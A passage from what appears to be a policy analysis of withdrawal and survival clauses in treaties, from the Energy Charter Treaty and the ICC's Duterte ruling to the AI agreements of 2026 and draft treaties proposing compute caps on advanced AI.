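Rejoining is easy under international law only because the other parties kept both treaties in force. Galbraith points out that a president cannot revive a two-party treaty this way, since the former partner would have to agree. If re-entry is so quick that each new president can reverse the last one's decision within months, other governments have little reason to plan around American membership.

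### The Energy Charter Treaty

The Energy Charter Treaty of 1994 protects foreign investors in energy. Western governments wanted their companies to invest in the former Soviet bloc, where a new government might seize an oilfield or change the rules after a company had paid for it. If a member treats an investor unfairly or takes its property without compensation, the investor can bring a claim before an international arbitration tribunal.

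The treaty's protection would have done little for companies if a government could leave and then seize the oilfield. Article 47 therefore has a survival clause, under which investments made before a state's withdrawal takes effect stay protected for another twenty years.

Italy gave notice at the end of 2014 and left the treaty on 1 January 2016, so its duties towards existing investors last until 2036. Rockhopper, a British company, had a stake in an oilfield off Italy's Adriatic coast. Italy's parliament banned new drilling close to the shore, and in late January 2016, about four weeks after the exit, the government refused the company permission to produce oil. Rockhopper brought a claim anyway, and in August 2022 a tribunal ordered Italy to pay about €190 million plus interest.

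A review committee annulled the award in June 2025 because one of the arbitrators had failed to disclose past criminal proceedings against him in Italy. The annulment did not concern the survival clause, and the company could still bring its claim again before a new tribunal.

The clause did not keep other states in the treaty, even though each party that left faced twenty more years of possible claims. France, Germany and Poland left in 2023, followed by several more European countries and, in June 2025, the European Union. Many of them objected that the treaty protected investments in fossil fuels and could make climate policy more expensive.

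The EU's members tried to stop the treaty's survival clause from applying among themselves. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that an investor from one member state could not use the treaty's arbitration against another member state. In June 2024 the EU and every member except Hungary declared that the survival clause could not support such claims either, and they drew up an agreement to confirm this. International law generally lets some parties to a treaty change it among themselves if they don't affect the other parties' rights.

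This has only partly worked. Arbitrators derive their authority from the Energy Charter Treaty, and nearly all tribunals that have considered the EU's objection have rejected it. Investors can then ask courts outside the EU to enforce an award against a state's property. Australia's High Court ruled in 2023 that Spain could not use state immunity to stop Australian courts from recognizing such an award. Inside the EU, investors are much less likely to collect, because EU law treats these awards as invalid.

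An agreement among EU members also does not affect investors from outside the EU. Britain left the EU in 2020, so the agreement would not stop a claim like the one brought by Rockhopper, a British company. To remove that risk, Italy would need a similar agreement with Britain and with every other non-EU country whose companies had invested in Italian energy before 2016.

Of the four devices, this one has imposed the clearest cost on a state after its exit. It depends heavily on tribunals, and also on claimants with a reason to use them. A company that has lost an oilfield will pay lawyers for years to recover its losses, whereas governments often prefer to overlook a breach by a state whose help they need. If a state leaving an AI treaty owed its remaining duties only to other governments, no investor would have a claim to bring.

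### The Rome Statute

The Rome Statute of 1998 set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. A leader who fears prosecution has a reason to withdraw his country. Article 127 requires a year's notice and has two main protections against withdrawing to escape prosecution. Withdrawal does not release a state from obligations that arose while it was a party, and it does not affect "any matter which was already under consideration by the Court" before the withdrawal took effect. The first protection repeats the general rule on duties after exit, and the second keeps open a forum for enforcing them.

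The Philippines joined the ICC in November 2011. As president from 2016, Rodrigo Duterte led a "war on drugs" in which police and gunmen killed thousands of people. The ICC Appeals Chamber's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Rodrigo Roa Duterte* (2026) sets out what followed. On 8 February 2018 the prosecutor announced a preliminary examination to decide whether to ask the judges to authorize a full investigation. The Philippines gave notice of withdrawal 37 days later and ceased to be a party on 17 March 2019. The judges did not authorize an investigation until September 2021. In March 2025 Philippine police arrested Duterte, and the government surrendered him to the court on the 12th.

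Duterte's lawyers argued that the court had acted too late. Under Article 12, the court may act on the prosecutor's own initiative if the state concerned "is" a party, and by 2021 the Philippines no longer was. They also argued that a preliminary examination was too informal to count as a matter under consideration, and that the one-year notice period had already given the prosecutor enough time to act.

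On 22 April 2026 the Appeals Chamber rejected the appeal by a majority. It accepted much of the first argument, agreeing that a state must normally be a party when the court exercises its jurisdiction, because a right to withdraw would mean little if the court could open new cases indefinitely. But the judges held that Article 127 preserves the court's power over matters already before it. They counted a preliminary examination as such a matter because the statute places legal duties on the prosecutor even at that stage. They added that a state should not be able to escape the court's jurisdiction by giving notice of withdrawal as soon as it learns of an examination.

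The ruling went further than the court's decision on Burundi, the first country to leave. In that case, the judges authorized an investigation two days before the withdrawal took effect in October 2017, so they did not have to decide what would happen if they acted after that date.

Duterte's lead lawyer, Nicholas Kaufman, complained to GMA News that the judges had not explained when an examination becomes a matter before the court, and that an investigation might now open twenty years after a state had left. He has a point, since the judges set a deadline for starting an examination but none for finishing it. A prosecutor could open one with little effort during the notice period and leave it pending for years. But under any stricter deadline, a government would benefit from obstructing the examination until time ran out.

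The judges confirmed the charges the next day. Duterte pleaded not guilty when his trial opened on 30 November 2026, as AFP's *Duterte pleads not guilty at start of blockbuster ICC trial* (2026) reports. The Philippines had left the court more than seven and a half years earlier. The survival clause made the trial possible, but it covers only crimes up to 16 March 2019, so the ICC cannot try Duterte for anything done in the Philippines during his remaining three years as president.

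Article 127 of the Rome Statute did not secure Duterte's arrest. It preserves a state's duty to help with investigations that began before it left the ICC, and the Philippine investigation began afterwards. Ochoa (2026), in *A Not So Clean Break*, notes that the Philippine Supreme Court had said in 2021 that the country still had to accept the ICC's jurisdiction over the period when it was a member. Even so, the government cooperated little until Duterte's successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., fell out with the Duterte family. Burundi has a clearer duty to cooperate, because the ICC began investigating there before Burundi's withdrawal took effect, yet Ochoa describes murder, torture and disappearances continuing there with almost complete impunity.

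The one-year notice period also helped the court by giving Hungary time to reverse its decision to leave. Hungary announced its withdrawal in 2025, but its parliament cancelled the withdrawal in late May 2026, days before it would have taken effect.

A survival clause of this kind also depends on the court lasting. The United States, which never joined the Rome Statute, has imposed sanctions on the ICC. Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, has warned that the sanctions could paralyse the court by April 2027 and derail Duterte's trial, according to the Daily Tribune's *Nemesis bares Duterte lifeline* (2026). Article 127 names no other body that could take over the case.

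## AI agreements in 2026 and how a state would leave them

The first treaty specifically about AI, a Council of Europe convention from 2024, was still not in force in December 2026. The United States and China have made only political promises to each other about AI, and American AI companies have made voluntary ones to the White House. A state or company can drop such a promise without notice.

| Commitment | Participants | Legal force in December 2026 | How a participant would leave |
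|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI, 2024 | 20 states and the European Union have signed | Treaty, not yet in force | Once it is in force, by three to four months' notice |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | United States, China | Political promise | By stopping |
| Human involvement in military decisions, November 2026 | United States, China | Political promise | By stopping |
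| White House accord, September 2026 | US government, AI companies | Voluntary | By stopping |
| Rules on autonomous weapons | States in UN talks | No text yet | Depends on the form the rules take |

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organization of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. Its AI convention, which opened for signature in Vilnius, requires governments to ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a Dutch government status table, lists the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan among the signatories in October 2026. Only the EU had ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026.

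The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but not the three. If the fifth ratification came in December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027. China took no part in the negotiations and has not signed. Once the convention is in force, the Council could invite China to join only if every party agreed.

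A state that has only signed a treaty can leave even more easily than a party. The Vienna Convention bars a signatory from defeating the treaty's object and purpose, but only until the signatory makes clear that it does not intend to join. The United States gave such notice for the Rome Statute in 2002, in a short letter to the UN.

After the convention enters into force, Article 35 will let any party denounce it "at any time" by notifying the Council's Secretary General. The exit takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed, so a state whose notice was received on 10 January would be out on 1 May. The state would not have to give reasons, and there is no lock-in period, wartime limit or survival clause. The notice period is about as short as in the older arms-control treaties, but those require the state to claim extraordinary events. A party's first report on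 what it has done is due two years after it joins, so a government could join and leave without submitting one.

A party can also reduce its duties without leaving. It may either apply the convention's principles directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". Voluntary measures are one acceptable way of doing this, according to the convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). Norway has declared that it will apply the principles to companies, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. A party may change its declaration at any time, and the convention sets no notice period.

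The convention's largest gaps are in its scope. Parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, whether a government agency or a private contractor carries them out. It does not cover national defence. It also excludes most research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights.

The Council of Europe reads these exclusions fairly narrowly. The convention still covers a system with both civilian and security uses when its purpose is civilian, and it covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. Once a system leaves the laboratory, it must in principle comply, and so must the way it was designed. Even so, a government could train a very powerful model for its armed forces without breaching the convention. According to an EU legal text on EU Monitor, the EU will carry out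 the convention mainly through its AI Act, which also excludes systems used exclusively for national security.

These exclusions remove the usual reason for leaving an arms-control treaty. A party that felt threatened by a rival's military AI could build its own and remain a member. Leaving would also free a state from few obligations, because the convention is not intended to create new human rights. A European government that left would still have to protect the same rights under the European Convention on Human Rights.

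The convention may therefore keep its members for decades, but that would be weak evidence about the proposed treaties to limit advanced AI.

### What the United States and China have promised

President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. Afterwards, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The next exchange is due by November. The two countries also agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced the channel and faster work on military crisis communications.

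Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, but the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. Either government could keep quiet about a serious one and claim it had broken no promise.

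The American government also does not want the talks to lead to much more. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A binding agreement is therefore unlikely to come out of the talks while he and his colleagues are in charge.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the result in a television interview the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then described the agreement as covering "major military actions". The first version would bar a drone from choosing a target by itself, while the second would probably allow it as long as a person had ordered the operation.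 A government that wanted more freedom could adopt the looser reading.

Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the agreement. Earlier the same week, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent.

### The companies' promises to the White House

On 29 September 2026, AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

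The law of treaties does not apply to the accord, because companies are not states. A company that stopped complying would risk angering a government that regulates it and may buy its products, but how strongly this deters companies could depend on who is president. The accord also gives other countries no rights. China would have no legal basis to object if the accord lapsed, even if it had relied on the audits when deciding how much to restrain its own companies.

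### What a government gives up by not being bound

Whether an agreement is legally binding depends on what its parties intend. Kartchner and Pitman (2002), in *Alternative Approaches to Arms Control in a Changing World*, give the example of a 1986 agreement on military activities in Europe, whose text called its measures "politically binding". Such an agreement needs no exit clause because it creates no legal obligations for a state to withdraw from. If one party leaves, the others have no right to notice or an explanation, but they can complain and retaliate, as Western governments did when they accused the Soviet Union of violating the human-rights promises in the non-binding Helsinki Final Act of 1975.

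In rare cases a political promise is legally binding. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself by publicly stating that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. A government would have trouble using that ruling to hold the United States or China to the Shenzhen agreement, because it would have to show that the two countries meant to be bound, and neither accepts the Court's general jurisdiction.

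The best argument for non-binding promises is that they can be made quickly, and the best example is the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its tactical nuclear weapons, which are shorter-range weapons for use on a battlefield or at sea. Soviet President Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. The two countries had just spent nine years negotiating START, a treaty on their long-range nuclear weapons. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which is binding, has been open for signature for more than two years and has not entered into force.

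The two presidents made only public statements, with no joint text. As Kartchner and Pitman recount, the United States removed all its nuclear weapons from South Korea and from its surface ships but kept some bombs in Europe. Moscow withdrew its tactical weapons from Central Europe but kept others on its own European territory. Treaty negotiators might have argued for years over whether these steps were equal.

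The timing helped because the Soviet Union was falling apart, and both governments had reason to move the weapons to safer places before someone lost control of them. The United States also had much less need after the Cold War for the weapons it was giving up. Because the promises suited both sides, they needed little enforcement.

The initiatives' weaknesses became clearer once relations worsened. They did not provide for inspections, so the United States could not confirm how many weapons Russia had destroyed. In its 2018 review of nuclear policy, the Pentagon accused Russia of violating them. The two countries had no agreed text to settle the dispute and no commission to hear it.

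Kartchner and Pitman argue that parallel promises work only for fairly simple kinds of behaviour or weapons. The US-China incident channel is simple enough. It takes little effort to maintain, and each government benefits if the other does not mistake an AI accident for an attack. If one side stopped answering, the other would notice the next time it called, though that might be during a crisis.

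Human control over military decisions is much harder to promise informally. Outsiders cannot tell whether an officer or a program chose a target, and a government that feared losing a fast-moving battle would be tempted to take the officer out of the decision. A treaty with a long notice period would not solve this problem unless the parties also found a way to check compliance.

American law also limits what a president can agree to informally. According to Kartchner and Pitman, Congress in 1993 barred the president from reducing or limiting the armed forces or their weapons "in a militarily significant manner" without a treaty or new legislation. The Shenzhen promise probably falls outside this rule because it concerns how the forces make decisions rather than how many weapons they have. The rule might cover an informal deal to cap the computing power available to the military.

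An executive agreement is more formal than an informal understanding but doesn't need the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty does. It binds the United States under international law, and a president can sometimes conclude one without a new vote in Congress. Kartchner and Pitman list two that closely resemble the AI incident channel, a 1987 agreement with the Soviet Union on centres for reducing nuclear risks and the 1988 agreement on giving notice of missile launches. Trump and Xi could turn their channel into a similar agreement that defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one and requires several months' notice before either side closes the channel. This would take longer than issuing a fact sheet but far less time than negotiating a treaty to limit AI, and neither country would have to give up any capability.

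### The UN decision on autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draw up a text. The governments left open whether the text will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

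The choice will determine how a state could leave. Governments have held these talks under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which regulates weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers through separate protocols. If the new rules became another protocol, the convention's exit clause would apply. It requires a year's notice and, like the Mine Ban Convention's, keeps a state that is at war from leaving until the war ends. These terms would be much stricter than those of the Council of Europe's convention, and the protocol would cover the military uses that the Council left out.

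The lock on withdrawal would apply to the states most likely to want autonomous weapons, and Ukraine's suspension of the mine ban suggests that a desperate government might suspend its obligations anyway. A non-binding text would avoid that problem, but a state could then abandon the rules on the first day of a war. The convention's members normally decide by consensus, so the United States or Russia could block a binding protocol. Other governments could adopt a treaty outside the convention, as Canada and its partners did with mines, but it would not bind the United States or Russia.

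## Exit clauses in draft treaties to limit advanced AI

The agreements of late 2026 do not limit how powerful an AI system a government may train. Researchers have proposed treaties that would, and three of their proposals include terms for leaving. Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offers a short draft based partly on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains fifteen draft articles with a commentary on each. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) contains no treaty text but recommends exit terms for a treaty.

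All three would cap the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, that a developer may use to train an AI system.

| | Miotti | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | No end date | Unlimited | 5 years, with a possible extension of 2 |
| Grounds for leaving | Extraordinary events, as the state decides | Extraordinary events, as the state decides | Extraordinary events |
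| Reasons required | Statement of the events | None | Not specified |
| Notice period | 6 months | 12 months | 4 months |
| Computing hardware | No duty to give it up | State removes or disables it | No duty to give it up |
| After exit | No special duties | No access to AI chips; exposure to sanctions and force | Not specified |
| Who may relax the limits | A new international agency | A technical body, unless the US or China objects | The parties, on a new body's proposal |

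### The compute cap of 2023

Miotti's treaty would ban AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and regulate those trained with more than 10^21. The parties would review the ban's threshold at least once a year and lower it as better algorithms got more out of the same computing power.

The draft's exit clause follows the usual arms-control formula. A state must give the UN Secretary-General six months' notice and state the extraordinary events that led it to withdraw. It does not have to notify the Security Council, although parties must report suspected dangerous AI development to the Council. Two ratifications would bring the treaty into force, so it might begin with two members and end when either left.

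A departing state would keep everything it needed to resume developing the banned AI systems. The draft doesn't ban the hardware used to train them, so a government could lawfully expand its data centres during the six months before its withdrawal took effect, then begin a previously forbidden training run that day. Japan prepared in a similar way during the last years of the naval treaties. Miotti was still calling for a ban in June 2026, in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026).

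### What the MIRI draft takes from a departing state

Scher and colleagues want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to do it safely. They think that could take decades. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP. Any chip cluster more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

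Article XV, on withdrawal, begins with the usual extraordinary-events clause. A departing party must give twelve months' notice to the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's inspectorate. Unlike most arms-control treaties, the draft does not require the party to state what the events were or to notify the other parties.

The next paragraph of the article goes beyond any withdrawal clause the authors could readily find. During the twelve months, the departing state must help the inspectors certify that it will be unable to train or run dangerous AI after it leaves. It must either send its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment abroad, to places the treaty's Executive Council approves, or permanently disable them.

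These terms would affect much more than AI companies. Every supercomputer counts as a large cluster. The draft's definition of an advanced chip covers any chip made with a 28-nanometre process or better, which includes many chips for phones and cars. Read literally, the article would make a country such as South Korea dismantle much of its electronics industry to leave the treaty.

After withdrawing, the state would lose access to AI chips, as every non-member does. It would also remain exposed to cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes, which Article XII calls "Protective Actions". Any party may take these actions against a state, member or not, if there is credible evidence that the state is developing superintelligence or is about to. The actions must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, members should first try sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council.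 A state that uses force must publish its reasons and stop once the threat has ended.

The authors believe that a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, so they cannot accept even one breakout. They also fear that if one country left the treaty to race to build one, others would follow. In a separate post, MIRI adds that a departing member would be more dangerous than most outsiders because members would own most of the world's AI hardware. Dismantling that hardware in advance should make the use of force less likely. The authors wrote the threat of force into the text because they expect an explicit threat to deter more, and because the treaty can then limit how force is used.

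The drafters have doubts about how well this would work. They note that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions. They call their terms "minimal deterrence methods" and mention stronger ones, such as switches that would let one country shut down another's chips. An earlier version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence. In that version, the writers describe themselves as "not well-versed in international law".

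### Is this still a right to leave?

A state that gave notice under Article XV would leave the treaty after twelve months. It could then turn inspectors away and ignore the treaty's restrictions on research. But it would not regain the ability to train advanced AI, which is the main reason a state would want to leave, and it would lose the chips it could have used as a member. In substance, the article is closer to a survival clause with no end date than to the "process for orderly withdrawal" described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

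The clause would work worst for a state that had discovered another party cheating, which is the best reason to withdraw. If China learned that the United States was secretly training a forbidden system, that would clearly be an extraordinary event, but to leave under Article XV, China would have to give up its own chips while the United States kept cheating. China would do better to suspend the treaty for material breach, as the United States did with the INF Treaty, because suspension carries no duty to dismantle anything. A very strict exit clause therefore gives governments a reason to allege a breach instead of withdrawing, even when they merely want to be free of the treaty. To prevent this, negotiators would have to settle what happens to a state's chips during a suspension.

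Article XV would also restrain the two founders much less than other members. At first, the United States and China would be the only members of the Executive Council, which decides by consensus. If a member kept its seat during its notice period, a departing United States could veto an inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had failed to dismantle its data centres, while a country without a seat, such as Brazil, would have no veto when it left. An earlier draft had a council of fifteen that usually decided by majority, but the United States and China would be less likely to join a treaty in which others could outvote them.

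The United States and China could also amend the treaty between them, and the amendment would bind every member. Under Article 40 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, an amendment does not normally bind a party that rejects it, but a treaty may provide otherwise, as this one does. A smaller member that objected could only withdraw, and it would then lose its computing industry. In the earlier version, any party could block an amendment.

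The draft also does not make withdrawal conditional on finishing the dismantling. A government that gave notice and then refused to cooperate would be breaking the treaty, but after a year it would arguably be free of the treaty and still have its chips. AILAC's rejected proposal for the Paris Agreement would have delayed withdrawal until a state had fulfilled its duties, and a similar rule could prevent this. But inspectors can never be certain that a large country has hidden nothing, so under such a rule a state might wait indefinitely for its certificate.

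Scher and colleagues concede that governments are not yet willing to sign such a treaty, but they expect that to change once leaders understand the danger. It is plausible that leaders who feared superintelligence enough to sign would have little wish to withdraw, but less plausible that their successors would feel the same. For example, George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty thirty years after Richard Nixon signed it.

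### Force against a former member

A treaty can impose duties that continue after a state leaves, as the Energy Charter Treaty does for twenty years. A state that left the MIRI treaty would have accepted Article XV when it joined, whereas under Articles 34 and 35 of the *Vienna Convention* a treaty creates no obligations for a state that never joined unless that state accepts them in writing. Members could still refuse to sell chips to either kind of state, subject to their trade agreements.

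A state cannot so easily agree in advance that others may attack it. *Internet Attacks*, a 2001 paper on cyber conflict, explains that under the UN Charter, states may use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorization. Self-defence must be proportionate and respond to a continuing threat that other means have failed to remove. Article XII has similar conditions and cites the Charter's right of self-defence. But a country that is training an AI system has not attacked anyone. Many governments accept that a state may strike first to stop an imminent attack, but far fewer accept force against a capability that might become dangerous later.

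The draft's definitions are meant to narrow this gap. They describe superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and they include a presumption that any unauthorized training above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. If a state had good evidence that a particular system could destroy humanity, its claim of self-defence would be strong, because it could not safely wait for the attack. The presumption alone would support a much weaker claim. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train its R1 model, four times the limit, and nobody could reasonably call R1 an armed attack. Better algorithms would make later models trained with the same amount of computation more capable, which is one reason the limit is low. Even so, a state that used force would need evidence about the system it was attacking.

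If Article XII permitted more than the Charter does, the Charter would prevail. The whole treaty would also be void if it conflicted with a peremptory norm, and lawyers widely regard the ban on aggression as one. Article 44 of the *Vienna Convention* does not allow a court to save such a treaty by removing the offending clause, so a badly drafted permission to use force could invalidate the inspections and chip controls too. Negotiators could avoid most of this risk by making every Protective Action subject to the Charter, though members would then have less freedom to act.

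Threats of force could also undermine a state's consent to the treaty. Article 52 voids a treaty obtained through the unlawful threat or use of force. MIRI proposes to pressure states outside the treaty by restricting trade, denying them chips and sabotaging their prohibited research. A country that joined for fear of being bombed could later argue that the treaty had never bound it, and that it therefore didn't have to follow the exit clause, including the duty to dismantle. Economic pressure alone would probably not support that argument.

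Scher and colleagues cite Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, as a precedent for action against a former party. The Security Council adopted that resolution and did not authorize force. It is a good precedent for the Council acting against a departed state, but not for a treaty's members acting on their own. Negotiators could make better use of it by requiring a departing state to notify the Council. The veto would still shield the United States, China and any country that a permanent member chose to protect.

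The paper's other examples include the Stuxnet cyberweapon, which destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010, the bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025. Iran and Iraq both belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty at the time, so none of these cases involves a state that had left it. They are evidence that powerful countries will use force to stop a weapons programme, but not that the law allows it. The paper claims little more than this, since it treats precedent as evidence that a measure is feasible, not that it would succeed. The 2025 strikes also hurt the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because Iranian lawmakers have since pushed harder to leave it.

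Article XII could still have some effect among the remaining members, who promise not to treat one another's Protective Actions as aggression and not to retaliate. If the United States bombed a data centre in a country that had left, China would have promised not to respond with sanctions. It is unclear whether the promise would still bind the bombed country.

### A five-year term

Finke asks how the limits should end if they succeed. None of the eight earlier agreements in Finke's survey provides for the whole treaty to end once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly deal with dissatisfied states. The survey contains some minor errors, such as listing the Non-Proliferation Treaty's notice period as six months instead of three, but they do not affect this finding.

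Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO would sign and that some other countries would keep a modest ability to develop AI. Nobody would be able to switch off anyone else's chips, so states would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

The cap on computing power would last five years. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing it, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. The parties would then have to agree to them. If they could not, they might extend the treaty by two years or end it. Any party could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke based the notice period on how quickly an outsider could build a large data centre.

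The new organization is modelled on the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer (a separate treaty from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties). The parties to the ozone convention committed mainly to research, then agreed on binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins, Finke would impose limits on AI first and then work out the conditions for lifting them.

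Finke used four criteria to rate seven ways of ending or relaxing the limits. Accuracy means a condition tracks the real danger, even if companies try to satisfy it only on paper or opponents of AI try to block it. Verifiability means the parties can tell when the condition holds. Sovereignty is a state's freedom to leave if its assessment changes, and precedent is the option's record in earlier treaties. Finke considers accuracy the most important, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

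| Option | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition for ending | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
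| Conditions set later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Only progress in preparedness, which includes safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, scores high for accuracy. But nobody yet knows how to define enough progress, so Finke leaves the definition to the new organization. One possible measure is whether paid testers can make a system produce harmful output. In one such test, open to the public, several people completely defeated the safeguards within five days.

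A clause allowing withdrawal for extraordinary events scores low for accuracy because a state may leave for reasons unrelated to whether AI has become safe. Finke includes the clause to protect sovereignty, arguing that a state is more likely to violate a treaty that leaves it too little freedom.

The ratings are one researcher's judgment, and some are debatable. Finke rates the precedent for having no ending condition as medium in the table but calls it low in the text. Finke also rates the absence of AI incidents as highly verifiable, while noting that it may be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused the harm.

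A larger problem is that the treaty would end if the parties couldn't agree on anything. A government that wanted to end the limits could reject every proposed condition for five years and then refuse an extension. Finke suggests that agreement among a chosen group of signatories might be enough. This would stop a minor party from blocking a decision, but probably not the United States or China. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, the limits continue unless both the United States and China accept a change, so either country could keep them in place indefinitely. A government that thought the danger had passed could leave only on the terms of Article XV.

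Five years is also a long time to rely on a fixed cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run at the cap after five years could produce a system as capable as one that would have needed 243 times as much computing power at the start. The MIRI draft restricts the research behind such gains, but Finke assumes a treaty that limits only computing power. The cap in such a treaty would restrain AI less each year unless the parties lowered it.

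### Could a treaty do without an exit clause?

Finke includes a withdrawal clause largely because an outsider might catch up. Finke would omit it if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, and cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the disputes over withdrawals from the ABM and Non-Proliferation treaties.

MIRI believes that a coalition could stop outsiders from catching up. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all AI processors, and three companies dominate the market for the memory those processors need. If China, the United States and its close allies all joined, MIRI considers it "virtually impossible" for an outsider to make state-of-the-art AI hardware. Better algorithms could eventually reduce the number of chips an outsider needed, though MIRI expects this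 to take many years. But if China and the United States paused without worldwide enforcement, Scher and colleagues expect the next country to catch up in a couple of years. Negotiators who left out an exit clause would be relying on enforcement to work.

The naval treaty is also poor evidence for leaving out a withdrawal clause, because it had one and Japan used it, although the clause did not allow a quick exit.

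A state may also want to leave because another member is cheating or because its own new government judges the danger differently. Without an exit clause, it would normally need every other party's consent or one of the Vienna Convention's limited grounds for leaving, and a state with neither might stay in the treaty and cheat.

### An outsider's advance as a change of circumstances

One of those grounds is a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke suggests it might apply if a state outside the treaty gained a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members. In most cases the plea would probably fail, because Article 62 requires that the parties did not foresee the change, and anyone negotiating an AI treaty is likely to foresee this one. Finke's proposal assumes that some outsiders can develop AI, and the MIRI draft denies chips to outsiders to hold them back.

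The state would also have to show that the old circumstances were an essential basis of its consent. It would have a good case, since few governments would accept a cap if they expected an outsider to overtake them. Negotiators could strengthen that case by stating in the preamble that the treaty depends on no outsider catching up, but that statement would also prove that they had foreseen the possibility.

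Finally, the change must radically transform the obligations the state still has to perform. A ban on training above 10^24 FLOP forbids the same training runs whether or not an outsider is ahead, although complying is more dangerous if one is. Hungary failed this test in the Danube case, but judges might take a threat to national security more seriously than a dam's poor economic return.

The plea would be most likely to succeed if negotiators had left out the exit clause because they believed that no outsider could catch up. The negotiating record might then show that they had not foreseen the change and had relied on it not happening. The state would still have to pass the third test, give three months' notice and answer any objections while the outsider kept building.

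An extraordinary-events clause gives states a much simpler way to withdraw if an outsider makes a breakthrough in advanced AI. Such a breakthrough is plainly related to the treaty's subject, and each state decides for itself whether its supreme interests are in danger. The United States wanted a way out of the 1963 test ban for much the same reason, because China might develop nuclear weapons outside the treaty.

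## How much warning a notice period gives when computing power grows

A state that leaves an AI treaty because an outsider is catching up still has to wait out its notice period while the outsider keeps working. The remaining parties use that time to check whether the departing state has been cheating, to persuade it to stay, and to prepare sanctions or resume their own work. A longer notice period makes all of this easier, but it also delays a state that has a good reason to leave.

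### Four months or twelve

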